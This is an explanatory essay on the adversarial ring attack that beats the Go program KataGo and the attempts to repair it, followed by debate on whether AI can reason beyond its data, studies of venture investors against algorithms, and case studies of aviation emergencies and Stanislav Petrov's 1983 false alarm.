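Wu explains how KataGo is trained in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how likely each player is to win. A search then plays out the promising moves and applies the network to the resulting positions, which gives better moves than the network would choose alone. KataGo plays a huge number of games against itself this way, and the network trains on the results until it can predict the stronger moves directly. The improved network then makes the search better, and the cycle repeats.

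KataGo's training distribution is therefore the set of positions that arise when KataGo plays KataGo. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. This usually does little harm, because a copy that makes a mistake the other can exploit loses games, and the network learns to avoid the mistake. But if neither copy plays towards some kind of position, it hardly ever comes up, and the network can continue to evaluate it wrongly. One example is a large group of stones that joins up in a ring, which Wu thinks occurs in training, but very rarely.

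### The ring attack

The attacker first builds a small group and lets the program surround it, until the surrounding stones link up in a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would defend the ring, but the program plays elsewhere, often with the slack moves of a player who is far ahead, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The attacker fills the ring's liberties one by one and captures it. Capturing so many stones usually wins the game, as long as the attacker has also secured enough of the rest of the board.

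Wu theorized that the network had learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for a ring. For example, if a running total passes from stone to stone, it can go round a ring and count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring has 8 liberties and the stones surrounding it have 12. The attacker needs 8 moves to capture the ring, and the program needs 12 to capture the attacker's stones, so the attacker is ahead. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it will get 16, and the program will seem to be ahead.

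A person can trace the ring with a finger and count each liberty once. Wu says rings can confuse people too, because a common rule of thumb for judging whether a group is safe gives the wrong answer for some rings. But people usually grasp the idea quickly once someone explains it.

### A program found the weakness

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but could not see the numbers inside it.

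The first adversary made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules in use. In 250 test games without search, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move, but it won three games. Those estimates have a Brier score of about 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible score. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, which stopped this attack completely. They trained another adversary against the protected program, and it learned the ring strategy.

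| Positions KataGo searched per move (approximate) | Games | Ring adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, early passing barred | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search helps, but searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, which is impractical. In most of the games it lost, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until late in play, often until one move before it lost the ring.

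The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player, so beating KataGo in this way isn't evidence of general skill at Go. Tony Wang, a co-author and a novice, beat the adversary by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to *Human games*, the team's page of game records.

### How much credit people deserve

Kellin Pelrine, another co-author, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks against several more top programs.

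Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* credits a second computer with discovering the weakness. That seems right, because professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about six years of computing on one high-end graphics processor. Chess players also prepare with computers and their wins still count, but the claim at issue is that people notice what a model misses, and here a program found the flaw first.

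People made better use of the discovery than the adversary did. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against another program, Leela Zero. Pelrine won 6 of his 9 games against Leela Zero at one setting, and also beat it at a much stronger one. The comparison is rough, because most of his games were against a weaker setting than the adversary faced, and the adversary was planning its moves as if it were still playing KataGo. Still, Pelrine could apply the idea to a different opponent, while much of what the adversary had learned seems to have been specific to KataGo. Wu also thinks people can pick up the concept from a few examples, but a network needs to train on many variations.

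### Weaknesses people found without help

Chess players learned to exploit computers long before anyone trained an adversary to do it. In what they called anti-computer chess, they avoided sharp exchanges, where calculation matters most, and locked the pawns together so that the game depended on slow plans. Garry Kasparov won a game this way against the program X3D Fritz in 2003, in a drawn match. The method worked because programs of that period could look only so many moves ahead, a general weakness that players understood and exploited deliberately. But these programs relied mainly on hand-written rules, so their failures are weak evidence about learned models.

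AlphaGo learned from data, and Lee Sedol beat it unaided. He lost the first three games of their match, but at move 78 of the fourth he wedged a stone into the centre of the board, and AlphaGo responded badly and lost. Lee found the move under pressure, but he lost the fifth game and left no method that others could repeat. One win is not enough to tell how much was insight and how much was luck in reaching a position that AlphaGo misjudged.

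A match in July 2026 better shows how people now compare with Go programs in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after months of study, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He began each game with two extra stones, worth roughly 18 points. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea’s top Go player Shin Jin-seo* reports that KataGo had never before lost to a professional given that head start, even in unofficial games.

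Shin noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, which must help an opponent who starts ahead. But he was not confident that he could win consistently with a two-stone head start. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying before the match that beating AI in an even game is "currently impossible". Although Shin, the best player in the world, needed two stones from KataGo, an amateur who knew about the ring could beat a version of it after giving it nine.

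### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated program, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs by training new attackers against each. The table gives the attackers' win rates when the repaired program searched 65,536 positions per move.

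| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Continue adding attack positions to KataGo's training (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Train KataGo and an attacker against each other in turn, for nine rounds | 42% |
| Build a new program with a transformer, a different type of neural network | 78% |

The new attacks that worked at this depth of search all used rings, but varied their size, their shape or the stones inside them. A person could handle these variations as easily as the original. The repaired programs had learned to handle the rings they trained on without learning a rule that covers the others.

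An attacker trained against the December 2023 version of KataGo found a flaw unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against a fairly shallow search but did less well against deeper ones.

The repairs did make some attacks harder. After the nine rounds of training, one new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defender, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move but 4% when it searched 4,096. The attacker that won 42% against a much deeper search had used 26% as much computing as the defender. Defending against any one known attack takes little computing, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection might work. Finding the attacks is harder. In the nine rounds,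 training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

The transformer was also a test of Wu's theory about counting. KataGo's network at the time passed information mainly between neighbouring points, while a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The transformer had the same weakness, so the way KataGo's network passed information can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself gains little from exploring unfamiliar positions.

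Progress since then has been partial. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024, final version 2025) combined the two kinds of network and cut the ring attack's average success from 70% to 24%. That attack already existed, and Tseng's experiments suggest that a newly trained attacker would do better. Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but he still considers the problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for examples to cover.

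KataGo moved to a transformer in 2026. The analysis service AI Sensei reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights but gives no results for rings. The earlier transformer failed on rings, so the change may not have fixed the problem.

### Average skill and worst-case skill

A program can have this weakness and still win nearly all its games. Let s be the share of games that reach a dangerous ring, a the program's win rate in all other games, and b its win rate in the ring games. Then

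overall win rate = (1 − s) × a + s × b

Suppose a program playing strong amateurs wins 99.9% of ordinary games but only 5% of games with a dangerous ring. If one game in 10,000 has such a ring, the program's overall win rate is 99.89%, and ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem. If an opponent can produce a ring in nine games out of ten, the win rate falls to 14.5%. This is a deliberate covariate shift, because the opponent has changed the mix of positions while the program plays exactly as before. The weather models trained without strong storms also looked normal in everyday tests, because such storms are rare.

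The ring attack shows that a program can play very well on average and still make a very large error. It doesn't show that people judge unfamiliar positions better in general, because the attackers searched specifically for positions that KataGo gets wrong. Testing the general claim would require drawing unusual positions at random and having people and KataGo play them out. In positions from ordinary games, KataGo is far stronger than any person. The transformer program also won two of its three games against professionals. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, one of those wins was a rematch in which the professional had agreed to avoid a pattern that exposed a gap in the program's play.

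The attackers could also practise as often as they liked against a program that never changed. A weakness in one version may not exist in another. For example, an adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones. Nobody can play millions of games against a human professional who never changes, so nobody knows how many such weaknesses people have. A professional who lost a large ring of stones would probably watch for the next one. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving programs a similar defence by updating them while an attacker is still learning.

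A dishonest loan applicant might search for the situations that a lender's model handles badly, whereas a hurricane's path doesn't depend on the forecast. If the lender uses the same rule all year and doesn't limit applications, one applicant can keep changing the forged payslips until an application succeeds, then tell others what worked. The lender can make this harder by limiting repeat applications and phoning employers to check the payslips, even without knowing which forgery the model would accept.

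## Founders and investors who bet against the evidence

The amateurs who beat KataGo had good evidence that it misjudged rings of stones, because another program had already exploited the flaw in thousands of games. Founders of new companies often bet against expert opinion without such evidence. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that new knowledge starts with bets like these, and that AI cannot make them.

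The usual view of rationality is that people should believe something only as strongly as the data support it. Felin and Holweg call this data-belief symmetry and accept that it works for routine decisions. But a new idea has little evidence for it at first and may have a lot against it. A person can believe in the idea anyway, form a theory of what would make it work, and run experiments that produce new evidence. Felin and Holweg think a language model can only restate what people have already written. They say a model trained in 1633 on every existing text would have contradicted Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the sun, because most of those texts put the Earth at the centre.

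The main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a machine could never carry a person. The physicist Lord Kelvin also thought such machines impossible. Wilbur Wright wrote in a 1900 letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother Orville divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to measure the lift of different wings. They found that the lift figures published by Otto Lilienthal, an earlier pioneer, were too high. They made their first powered flight in December 1903.

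### How Airbnb defied the data

*Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) makes the same case using Airbnb. In 2007, the company's founders proposed that travellers stay in people's homes instead of hotels. They had no data to suggest that this would work, and investors and hotel experts dismissed it. The founders' theory was that strangers didn't trust each other enough to do this, and that hosts and travellers had no efficient way to find each other. If a website could match them and build trust, for example through ratings, people might behave differently. The founders built the website and got the missing data from its users.

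The column calls this "counter-to-data" reasoning, but Airbnb's founders could accept all the old evidence and still expect a different result once they introduced ratings and a matching site. In the earlier lender example, the model was wrong because the health of the town's largest employer had never changed in the records. The lack of ratings and a matching site was a similar constant in the evidence on Airbnb's idea, and the founders saw it and changed it themselves.

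A small experiment with a new feature can outweigh a lot of old data collected without it. Suppose 1 visitor in 1,000 books a stranger's spare room on a site without ratings, and the founders think ratings would raise this to 20 in 1,000. Showing ratings to 1,000 visitors should produce about 20 bookings if they are right and about one if ratings make no difference. The founders could not have learned which was true from a million earlier visits to sites without ratings.

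### Does AI have to stay near its data?

The column supports its claim about AI with three kinds of puzzle that language models failed. In one, the solver gets an alphabet in which "u" and "b" have swapped places and has to continue a pattern of letters. In another, Alice has four brothers and one sister, and the solver has to work out how many sisters her brother has. The correct answer is two, but many models output one. The third is Chollet's ARC test, on which, according to the column, people still did far better than any algorithm.

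The ARC example is out of date, since AI has now scored 91% on the second version and 100% on the third. The other two examples come from studies published in 2024 and are poor evidence about models that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. AI has also proved long-open conjectures, which contradicts Felin and Holweg's statement that an AI model can't solve new problems. However, they said they were describing AI as it was then, and that future systems might reproduce the human reasoning they had in mind.

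Their historical examples also compare AI with the wrong people. LeConte and Kelvin were human experts, and they relied too heavily on past data. The Wrights' success is evidence that causal reasoning and experiments can beat extrapolation, but it doesn't show that people in general reason that way. A typical scholar in 1633 would probably have given the same answer about Galileo as the imaginary language model.

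A team at the University of Zurich has since built something like that model. It trained a set of language models, called Ranke-4B, only on texts from before a cutoff date, such as 1913. In Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues' *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), a published debate among eight scholars, Felin says that these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and cannot produce useful predictions about the future. But he gives no scores and no comparison with forecasts that people made in 1913. His claim covers every language model, and it is hard to reconcile with the AI forecasters that now roughly match the best human ones.

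A model's output doesn't have to match the most common view in its data. In *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024), Hunter asked a language model whether a table is conscious and got the answer no. When he told it to answer as a creative scientist, it produced a defence of the possibility. This shows only that a model can produce an unpopular belief on request, which is much easier than picking one that is true. Hunter's better argument is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, so a system that learns to choose its next action could learn to experiment. The ARC-AGI-3 results have since supported this argument, at least for games with fixed rules.

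The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes a narrower argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. AI models typically learn by reducing the errors in their predictions, but before Einstein's theory of gravity there was hardly any error to reduce, because Newton's physics fitted the data extremely well. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. Einstein started instead by imagining that a person in free fall would feel no gravity. Zahavy thinks that language models can't make such a leap, but that an AI that can run experiments inside a simulated world might.

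### Which experiment to run

In the debate, the strategy scholar Felipe Csaszar replies to Felin that people, too, learn only from past experience. He expects AI to make up for weak judgement by searching through millions of possible plans, much as Go programs search through moves. Karim Lakhani of Harvard adds that most innovation combines existing ideas, and that even the Wrights built on 30 years of other people's research and failures.

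Felin answers that combining ideas doesn't explain how anyone knows which combinations are worth trying. This is a serious objection when trials are expensive. A list of 100 items contains about 75 million combinations of five. A computer can check a proof or play out a Go position quickly, but testing a business takes money and often months, so someone has to choose a handful of ideas to test. Csaszar accepts that AI needs a clear measure of success to learn from, and he wants researchers to build benchmarks that would provide one.

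In a study by Csaszar and Ketkar (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, experienced investors rated plans from a language model higher, on average, than plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. But nobody carried out the AI's plans, and investors' opinions of start-ups don't reliably predict which will succeed.

### The founders nobody hears about

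Airbnb and the Wright brothers are famous because they succeeded. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example of flight "opportunistically", and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is deluded or merely ahead of its time. If nobody can tell until the results are in, an investor can't use the difference to decide whom to back.

Suppose 1,000 founders bet against the evidence and 2% succeed. The public hears about the 20 who succeeded, each with a true story about experts who said the idea would probably fail. But an expert who gave every founder a 2% chance was perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.02. If the founders each gave themselves a 90% chance, their score was 0.79, which is much worse.

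The 20 success stories also don't show whether the bets were wise. If each success pays back 100 times the money invested, backing all 1,000 founders returns $2 for every $1. If each pays back 20 times, it returns 40 cents. Anyone judging these bets needs to know about the 980 failures, the size of the payoffs, and how founders with more conventional ideas did.

The same problem affects investors' reputations. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) studied more than 100,000 people at American venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, and found that 5% of them generated 90% of the profits. Skill may explain part of this, but luck alone would produce some concentration. If equally skilled investors each back ten companies, and each company has a 2% chance of success, about 18% of the investors will have at least one winner.

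### Investors against algorithms

Studies that include the failures give a better idea of how good investors' judgement is. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used surveys and tax records for 121,936 French companies, most of which had no venture capital. They trained a model on companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, using facts available at the start, and tested it on companies founded in 2010. The investors' choices largely matched the model's predictions. The typical company that received venture capital ranked higher than 83% of all the new companies on the model's predicted chance of a successful sale or stock market listing.

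But investors also backed companies that the model correctly predicted would do badly, and missed others that it correctly predicted would do well. Lyonnet and Stern estimate that dropping the half of investors' choices that the model ranked lowest would have raised the average return per euro invested by 40%. Investing only in the model's top 1% of all companies would have raised it by nearly 200%. For example, if investors had earned €2 for each euro, the first change would have given them €2.80 and the second almost €6.

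The larger figure probably overstates what an investor could have earned. Many of the companies never sold shares to a venture capitalist, so Lyonnet and Stern had to estimate what the returns would have been, and some founders may not have wanted the money. When they considered only companies in the same industries and places as those that investors had backed, the gain fell to 50%. But venture capital should have helped the companies that received it, which gave the investors' choices an advantage over the model's.

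The investors' mistakes are a problem for Felin and Holweg because the investors were relying on the past, and did so less accurately than the model. Lyonnet and Stern found that investors gave too much weight to features that past successes had in common. Graduates of elite schools were three times as likely to get funding as their predicted success justified, founders in Paris twice as likely, and men 1.4 times as likely.

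An American study by Diag Davenport had similar results. Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022) reports that he studied 16,054 companies from the top 100 start-up training programmes between 2009 and 2016. According to LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, Davenport trained his model on companies from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on those from 2014 to 2016. Up to half of the investments were predictably bad, meaning that the model expected lower returns from them than from ordinary alternatives such as a stock index. Davenport estimates the lost returns at about $900 million on $9 billion of investment. He too found that investors relied too much on founders' backgrounds. However, his gain came from avoiding poor companies, so it is not evidence that the model could have identified a rare success like Airbnb.

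### What data-driven investors miss

The best evidence for Felin and Holweg's side comes from venture capital firms that adopted machine learning and similar methods. In *Data-driven Investors* (2023), Bonelli found that these firms shifted their money towards start-ups that resembled earlier ones. They became better at avoiding failures among those start-ups, but less likely to back a company that went on to a rare, major success. Felin takes this as proof that statistical prediction fails where novelty matters. James Evans, a sociologist in the same debate, reports a similar pattern in research, where scientists who use AI receive more citations but study a narrower range of questions.

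Part of the problem may be that investors use models to predict the chance of success rather than the expected return. Suppose one start-up has a 50% chance of returning three times the investment, and another has a 3% chance of returning 100 times. The first is much more likely to succeed, but the second is worth twice as much on average. A model that ranks companies by their chance of success will put these two in the wrong order, even if its probabilities are perfect. An investor could correct this by ranking companies by expected return, although there are few big successes from which to estimate it.

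Bonelli also studied people who use models, so some of the change may come from how they use the models. The tools don't make investors more conservative in every respect. ECGI's *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists* reports that investors who adopted them made about 20% more investments a year outside their usual networks, in unfamiliar places and industries. A start-up can have a familiar business model and still come from somewhere that investors used to ignore.

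These findings are compatible. Davenport and Bonelli both suggest that data help investors avoid failures. Lyonnet and Stern's model could also identify unusually successful companies, but an unusually successful company need not have an unprecedented idea. None of the three studies tested whether a person can recognise a good idea when the records contain nothing similar.

Felin and the column both cite a 2025 study by Gius of start-up competitions, which found that disagreement among the judges was the best predictor of a company's success. If four judges score one company 5, 5, 5 and 5 and another 1, 1, 9 and 9, the averages are the same, but by this finding the second company is the better bet. A spreadsheet can calculate how far apart the scores are, although Felin thinks AI is badly equipped to recognise disagreement. As in the old studies of clinicians, people supply the observations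 and a formula may be the best way to combine them. The finding also doesn't help an individual judge, who can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the 1s or the 9s are right.

### When founders can change the outcome

A founder who predicts that people will rent out their homes can spend years making it happen, whereas a hurricane forecaster can't change the storm. The founder's advantage may therefore come from acting well, even if the forecast is no better than anyone else's.

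Suppose an idea has a 2% chance of working. Launching the company costs $1 million and brings in $30 million if the idea works. The launch loses $400,000 on average, so the sceptics are right to advise against it. Now suppose a $20,000 trial would show for certain whether the idea works. A founder who runs the trial, and launches only if it succeeds, gains $560,000 on average. Real trials are less conclusive, but they can still make an idea worth pursuing when launching without a trial would lose money on average.

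The founder in this example doesn't have to disagree with the sceptics. Someone who accepts the 2% figure should run the trial too, and so should an AI agent with a budget. This weakens Felin and Holweg's claim that people need beliefs that go beyond the evidence. The founder needs a good idea for a trial and the willingness to stop if it fails.

Conviction may also matter as a motive, which is partly how Felin and Holweg treat belief. People seem to need a motive to spend years on something that will probably fail. Kelvin, who had no faith in flight, declined even to join a society for studying it. The strong belief that keeps a founder working long enough to solve the problem can also keep them spending after the trials have failed.

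Randomised trials can test whether better reasoning helps founders, because researchers follow every participant, including those whose companies fail. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg cite a trial with entrepreneurs in Tanzania, by a team including the management scholar Arnaldo Camuffo, as one of the studies that they say have validated their approach. Such trials compare founders who are taught to form and test theories against those who aren't. They can show that the method works for people, but not that people use it better than an AI would.

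Founders and investors also have a competitive reason to depart from the usual forecast. If every investor uses the same model, they will all bid for the same companies and push up the price, so even an accurate prediction may earn little. Felin and Holweg conclude that a company needs a theory its rivals don't share. Csaszar replies that a tool everyone has can still give some firms an advantage, as the internet did for Amazon and Google, which understood earlier than others what it made possible.

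Lakhani proposes settling the argument with tournaments in which people alone, people with AI, and eventually AI agents alone work on the same strategic problems. If the entrants only wrote plans, the contest would leave out most of what founders do. A fair test would give each entrant the same budget, let them run experiments and change course, and count the money they had at the end.

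## Crews and officers facing what no manual covered

The crew of a crippled airliner have minutes to choose and can't test a landing first, whereas a founder can often try an idea and drop it if it fails. The usual examples of people improvising well when no rule applied are two emergencies in the air and one in a Soviet command centre. All three are famous because they ended well, or better than anyone expected, so they have the same selection problem as stories of successful founders. But investigators studied the two flights in detail, and other pilots later tried in simulators to repeat one crew's landing and to fly the return that the other crew had rejected.

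### Steering with the engines

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board when part of its tail engine burst. The failure disabled all three hydraulic systems that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The plane, a DC-10, could fly on any one of the three but had no manual backup. *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, says that the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had all considered losing all three too unlikely to need a procedure.

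The crew soon knew the hydraulics had failed, because the gauges read zero and the plane didn't respond to the controls. They tried an emergency generator that powers a backup pump, which made no difference, and radioed the airline's maintenance centre, which had nothing else to suggest. They still had a working engine under each wing. When the plane went into a right-hand turn, the captain reduced thrust on the left engine and the wings began to level. More thrust on one side swings the nose round, which tilts the wings and turns the plane, while more thrust on both sides makes it climb. An off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger offered to help, and the captain had him work the two throttles, one in each hand.

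The hardest part was timing. Without its usual controls, the plane rose and sank in a cycle of about a minute. Well-timed changes in thrust can damp this cycle, but a manoeuvre could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. If a pilot adds thrust because the plane is sinking, and the effect arrives half a cycle later when the plane is climbing, the extra thrust makes the swing worse. The instructor therefore had to adjust the thrust for what the plane would be doing half a minute later.

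The crew reached Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed, and touched down at the start of a runway, slightly left of centre. Over the last 20 seconds the plane averaged 215 knots and sank 27 feet per second. The right wing dropped about 100 feet above the ground, less than four seconds before impact, so no change in thrust could have raised it in time. The plane broke up and caught fire. The crash killed 111 people, another passenger died of injuries a month later, and 184 survived.

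They had some luck. An instructor was on board, it was daylight with 15 miles of visibility, and the airport's emergency services had held a drill the month before.

The NTSB then asked airline captains, instructors and test pilots to fly the same damaged plane in a simulator. They could control the speed, touchdown point, direction or rate of descent separately, but controlling all four at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event" and concluded that nobody could train for it. It also concluded that the damaged plane could not have landed successfully on a runway, and that the crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations. The crew's achievement was to bring the plane to an airport where rescuers were waiting. How it hit the ground was partly chance, and the summary of the tests does not include the number of survivable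 attempts, so the crew's landing cannot be compared with them.

The situation was also less new than it seemed. In 1985 the crew of a Japanese Boeing 747 had also tried to steer with the engines after losing all four hydraulic systems, but the plane crashed and more than 500 people died.

### Software that lands on thrust alone

NASA began work on a remedy in 1989, after about ten military and civilian incidents over 20 years in which crews lost their main flight controls. About 1,200 people died in these incidents, according to NASA (2001). NASA's Propulsion Controlled Aircraft software lets a pilot set a flight path and a heading, then continually adjusts the engines using measurements of the plane's motion. *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) describes tests on an MD-11, the DC-10's successor. The MD-11 needed only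 new software in its existing computers.

NASA dates the first landing of a transport aircraft on engine power alone to 29 August 1995. The test flights totalled 25 hours and included three such landings. In related tests, pilots working the throttles by hand could keep every type of plane roughly on course but found a safe runway landing extremely difficult. Burcham and colleagues attribute this to the same problems the DC-10 crew had faced: thrust has only a weak effect on direction, engines respond slowly, and the plane oscillates. A computer can time corrections to a slow oscillation better than a person can.

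The MD-11 used in the tests was undamaged, and it made its first two landings at 175 to 180 knots with its flaps extended. The engineers turned off all its hydraulics only at altitude. Flight 232 had a damaged tail, a constant pull to the right, no flaps and a higher landing speed. The tests show that software can solve the general problem, but not that it would have saved Flight 232.

NASA's software doesn't learn from past emergencies. Like a numerical weather model, it relies on physical laws that still hold when the situation is new, and those laws were known before 1989. So it matters less than it may seem that people improvised first and automation followed. The accidents mainly gave NASA a reason to write the software. Until then, designers had thought the case too remote to plan for, which left the crew to deal with it. Even in 2001, NASA was writing about what the system could do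 "if used on commercial aircraft".

### Three and a half minutes over New York

US Airways Flight 1549 left LaGuardia Airport on 15 January 2009 with 155 people on board. About a minute and a half into the flight, each engine took in at least two Canada geese, which weighed about 8 pounds apiece. Regulators required the engine's core to withstand a bird of 2.5 pounds. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. Three and a half minutes later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the plane on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

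The crew of Flight 1549 had a checklist for losing both engines, but Airbus had reasonably written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where airliners spend most of their time. The flight never got much above 3,000 feet. The cockpit instruments couldn't show how badly the birds had damaged the engines, so the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them, which no pilot could have done. The crew got through about a third of the checklist and never reached the part about landing on water.

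Sullenberger immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, although the checklist left this until much later. The NTSB found that this kept the plane's electrical power on and preserved the automatic protection against stalling, which is a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. That protection was active for the last 150 feet of the descent, so the landing depended on automation as well as on his judgement.

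Choosing where to land took more judgement. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice", because if he fell short he would have had nowhere else to go. He thought Teterboro, in New Jersey, was too far, but the river was long, wide and smooth enough. This reasoning doesn't require an exact probability. If a failed return would have killed everyone on board, turning back would have saved more people on average only if the chance of reaching the runway was greater than the share who would survive a water landing. Someone who expected 80% to survive on the river would need to be more than 80% sure of reaching the runway, and even surer if the plane might hit buildings in Manhattan.

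The NTSB tested the alternative in an Airbus simulator in France, with pilots who knew exactly what was about to happen.

| Attempt | Runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate turn to LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Immediate turn to LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Immediate turn to Teterboro | 2 | 1 |
| Turn to LaGuardia, runway 13, after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

The pilots landed in only eight of 15 attempts even with no delay. The 35-second delay represented the time a real crew would need to understand the failure and decide. The NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival. That seems right, but the much-quoted result with the delay comes from a single run, and one run would fail half the time if a delayed return had a 50% chance of success.

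Sullenberger's flying was not as good as his decision. In the last 200 feet the plane was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall. It hit the water hard enough to damage the fuselage. The NTSB blamed this partly on stress and workload. When other pilots practised ditching in the simulator, they also came down much more steeply than the half-degree angle they were aiming for in 11 of 12 usable attempts.

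Luck helped the passengers greatly once they were in the water. The plane came down near a ferry terminal, and the first ferry arrived within about four minutes. The FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), a copy of the NTSB's conclusions, notes that the plane happened to carry equipment for long flights over water, although this route didn't require it. About 64 people used its forward slides as rafts.

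### What a computer could have told the crew

A program could have found the crew a runway if it had produced a route soon enough. In *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, Atkins (2010) ran the flight's recorded data through a landing planner her group had written in 2004 and 2005, changing only the details of the aircraft. The planner produced a route in less than a second. In *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017) did the same with a newer program from Carlos Varela's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

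The calculation starts from the glide ratio, which is how many feet a plane travels forward for each foot it loses. Paul and colleagues used 17.25 for this type of Airbus. In a turn, some of the lift pulls the plane sideways instead of holding it up, so

glide ratio in a turn = straight glide ratio × cos(bank angle)

With its wings tilted at 20 degrees, the plane has a glide ratio of 16.2 and turns with a radius of 12,319 feet. At 45 degrees, the glide ratio falls to 12.2, but the radius shrinks to 4,484 feet. The plane therefore loses about 2,390 feet of height in a half circle at 20 degrees and about 1,160 feet at 45 degrees. It loses height faster in the steeper turn but finishes much sooner, and from 3,000 feet the difference determines whether it can get back.

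Paul and colleagues found a route to LaGuardia if the turn began up to 28 seconds after the bird strike, or up to 36 seconds with a more generous glide ratio of 19. Atkins gives a lower figure, about 16 seconds, because she counted from the plane's highest point, which came about 16 seconds after the strike. The last position from which her program found a route has the same coordinates as Paul's 28-second position.

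About 22 seconds after the strike, Sullenberger told air traffic control that he was turning back towards LaGuardia. He ruled out returning there about 37 seconds later, when even the most generous time limit for turning back had passed. An instant answer from a computer might have led to an ordinary emergency landing. But the crew would have had to trust it at once, before they knew whether the engines would recover, and make a very steep turn at low altitude.

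After the time limit, the program would have been no help. Atkins's planner had a list of runways and no model of rivers, so it could not suggest the Hudson. A person looking out of the window could consider a landing place that wasn't on the list. Engineers could add rivers to the planner now that an airliner has landed on one. The planner was already several years old at the time of the 2009 landing, but no airliner had such a program on board.

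### Five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the 44-year-old officer on duty near Moscow, had to decide what to tell his superiors. WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) describes a tense year in which a Soviet jet had shot down a Korean airliner and hardliners in the Kremlin increasingly believed that an American attack was near.

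Petrov reported a malfunction, though he had little direct evidence of one and the satellites gave the warning their highest level of certainty. In All That's Interesting's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who ‘Saved The World’*, he recalls that more than two dozen safeguards were supposed to rule out false alarms. He reasoned mainly that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that he also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", and that a satellite had registered sunlight on the tops of clouds as a launch. A program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

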